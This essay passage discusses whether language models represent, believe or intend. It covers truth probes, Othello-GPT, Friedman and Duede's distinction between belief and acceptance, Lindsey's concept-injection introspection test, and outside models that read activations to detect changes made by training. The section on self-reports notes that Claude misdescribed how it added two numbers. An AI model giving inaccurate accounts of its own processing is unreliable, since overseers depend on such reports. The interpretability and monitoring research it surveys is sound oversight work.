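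They would also have to decide what counts as helping. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. "Warsaw" is then still the best prediction of what people will write, but it is the wrong answer to "What is the capital of Poland?" He argues that a model trained only to predict text succeeds when it gives the probable answer, but that a model also trained on human ratings of its answers can have the task of giving true ones. Human raters can reward only what they believe to be true, though, so this training favours true answers only where the raters' beliefs are correct.

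A 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to what Williams wants. They pushed the activations for a city away from its true latitude and longitude, and two models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations towards the true position helped slightly. But they did not test the rival explanation, that the models rely on patterns of words, and they marked answers as true or false although both models had learned only to predict text.

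The interventions on Othello-GPT worked well, but they don't settle the matter either. A list of moves determines the board completely, so a network that learned the moves correctly could not get the board wrong. Text about Poland, by contrast, can be out of date or false. The experiment shows that a network can build an internal record of something its input never displays, but it doesn't show what happens when the input doesn't match the world.

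### From representations to beliefs

A state can represent the world without being a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions on representation from different philosophical theories. The states should carry information about the world, affect the output, take part in sensible reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. They argue that language models meet all five, counting training as a form of selection.

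Beliefs, desires and intentions also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein are much less confident that language models have these. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive. They also admit that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the five conditions to some degree. They think language models meet them to a much higher degree, but a difference of degree makes it harder to say where representation starts.

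Friedman and Duede doubt that researchers can identify a system's beliefs by looking inside it with current methods. They start from other philosophers' proposal that a belief-like state should be mostly accurate, consistent with other such states, present across different topics, and used in producing behaviour. Researchers have looked for such a state by training probes to separate true sentences from false ones.

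An early probe for truth was trained on positive statements and failed on negated ones, so it had not found truth in general. Later researchers had more success. One team found two truth-related directions, a general one and one that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. Even a probe that works in every test might be detecting something that usually coincides with truth, such as what experts widely believe, rather than truth itself.

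Friedman and Duede mainly object that something other than belief could meet all four conditions. A barrister may accept in court that her client is innocent. She argues consistently from this, acts on it and may well be right, but she needn't believe it. We can find out by changing the situation. If she wouldn't lend him money or leave him alone with her children, she probably accepted his innocence only for the trial. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, whereas acceptance changes with practical stakes. A probe trained on sentences labelled true and false can't distinguish belief from acceptance.

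Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. When Claude writes a couplet, features for a possible rhyme become active before it writes the line that leads up to it. A second possible rhyme can also influence that line, which might suggest that the model has not committed to the first. They reply that people often plan with a Plan B. To tell whether the model has a commitment with a fallback or no commitment at all, we would have to see what it does when its first plan fails.

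Neuroscientists had studied how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals by applying a signal to the whole fish. After watching fish hunt, they realised that fish use signals that reach the whole body mainly to communicate, while prey produce small, local ones. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they had missed. Without observing the fish's behaviour, they would not have known what to look for.

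The argument is convincing about the probes used so far, but it doesn't rule out using measurements inside a model to help identify beliefs, and Friedman and Duede accept that such measurements may be useful. A researcher could vary the stakes and the evidence while recording the activations, which might even settle questions that behaviour leaves open. In a study that Friedman and Duede cite, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models read about or debate subjects such as single-use plastics, and both their stated opinions and their choices shifted afterwards. The models may have changed their minds, or they may have gone along with the conversation. If a well-tested direction for truth moved together with the answers, that would favour the first explanation.

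### Pointer readings from the inside

A researcher who looks inside a neural network still learns about it only through its effects. The numbers on her screen come from electrical states in a chip, and a probe computes another number from those numbers. Eddington would have called these results pointer readings. They describe the structure of what happens in the network, and if its states have an intrinsic nature beyond that structure, more readings won't reveal it.

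The readings reveal differences that outputs may hide. Someone who opens two boxes that behave identically can see that one counts button presses with a toothed wheel and the other with switches. She can also rule out mechanisms that no finite test excludes, such as a circuit that waits for the 101st press before lighting the lamp. For a large network, she can do this only in principle, because she would have to recognise the circuit among billions of weights. Researchers have done it for small networks, including the one that adds on circles.

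She can also change one part and leave the rest alone, which Mill could not do with his own mind. For example, she can remove a single feature from a copy of a network, run the copy on the same input and compare the outputs. This identifies causes of the network's behaviour, but it can't show which parts a feeling depends on unless someone already knows how to tell whether the network feels anything.

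### What a model reports about itself

Eddington made an exception for his own mind, which he thought he knew from within and not by pointer readings. Language models also describe what is going on inside them, but these descriptions are usually poor evidence, because a model can imitate what people write about themselves. Friedman and Duede note that models' descriptions of what they are doing are often misleading. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, rather than the parallel mechanisms the researchers had found.

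In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested such reports. He recorded the activations associated with a concept, added them to a Claude model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported an injected thought when he hadn't added one.

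A success rate of 20% is low, but far better than guessing, since the concept could have been almost anything. Imitation doesn't easily explain it, because the concept was nowhere in the text the model had received. In the successful cases, the model said it had noticed something before it named the concept, so it was not merely drawing a conclusion from its own words. This counts against the simpler explanation that planting "bread" just makes a model more likely to say "bread", as the amplified feature made Claude talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. The model may still have detected only that something was unusual, with the planted activations supplying the word.

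To an observer, these reports are text like any other output. Unlike most of a model's statements about itself, they could be checked, because Lindsey knew the right answer. A correct report shows that an inner state has affected the model's statement about that state. A car's oil-pressure light is also affected by the state it indicates, though it responds far less flexibly.

The ability would matter if understanding requires a system to have some access to its own states. Eddington's claim about himself was different, because his evidence was his own experience. Lindsey's test checks only whether the report matches the planted concept, so it would give the same result whether or not the model experienced anything.

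The model's view of its own states may not be especially privileged either. Goldstein and Levinstein describe later work by Karvonen and colleagues (2026), who trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These models could detect problems that further training had introduced, including in cases unlike those they had learned from. If an outside model can describe a system's states more accurately than the system can, which Eddington thought impossible in his own case, researchers have little reason to treat the system's own account as decisive.
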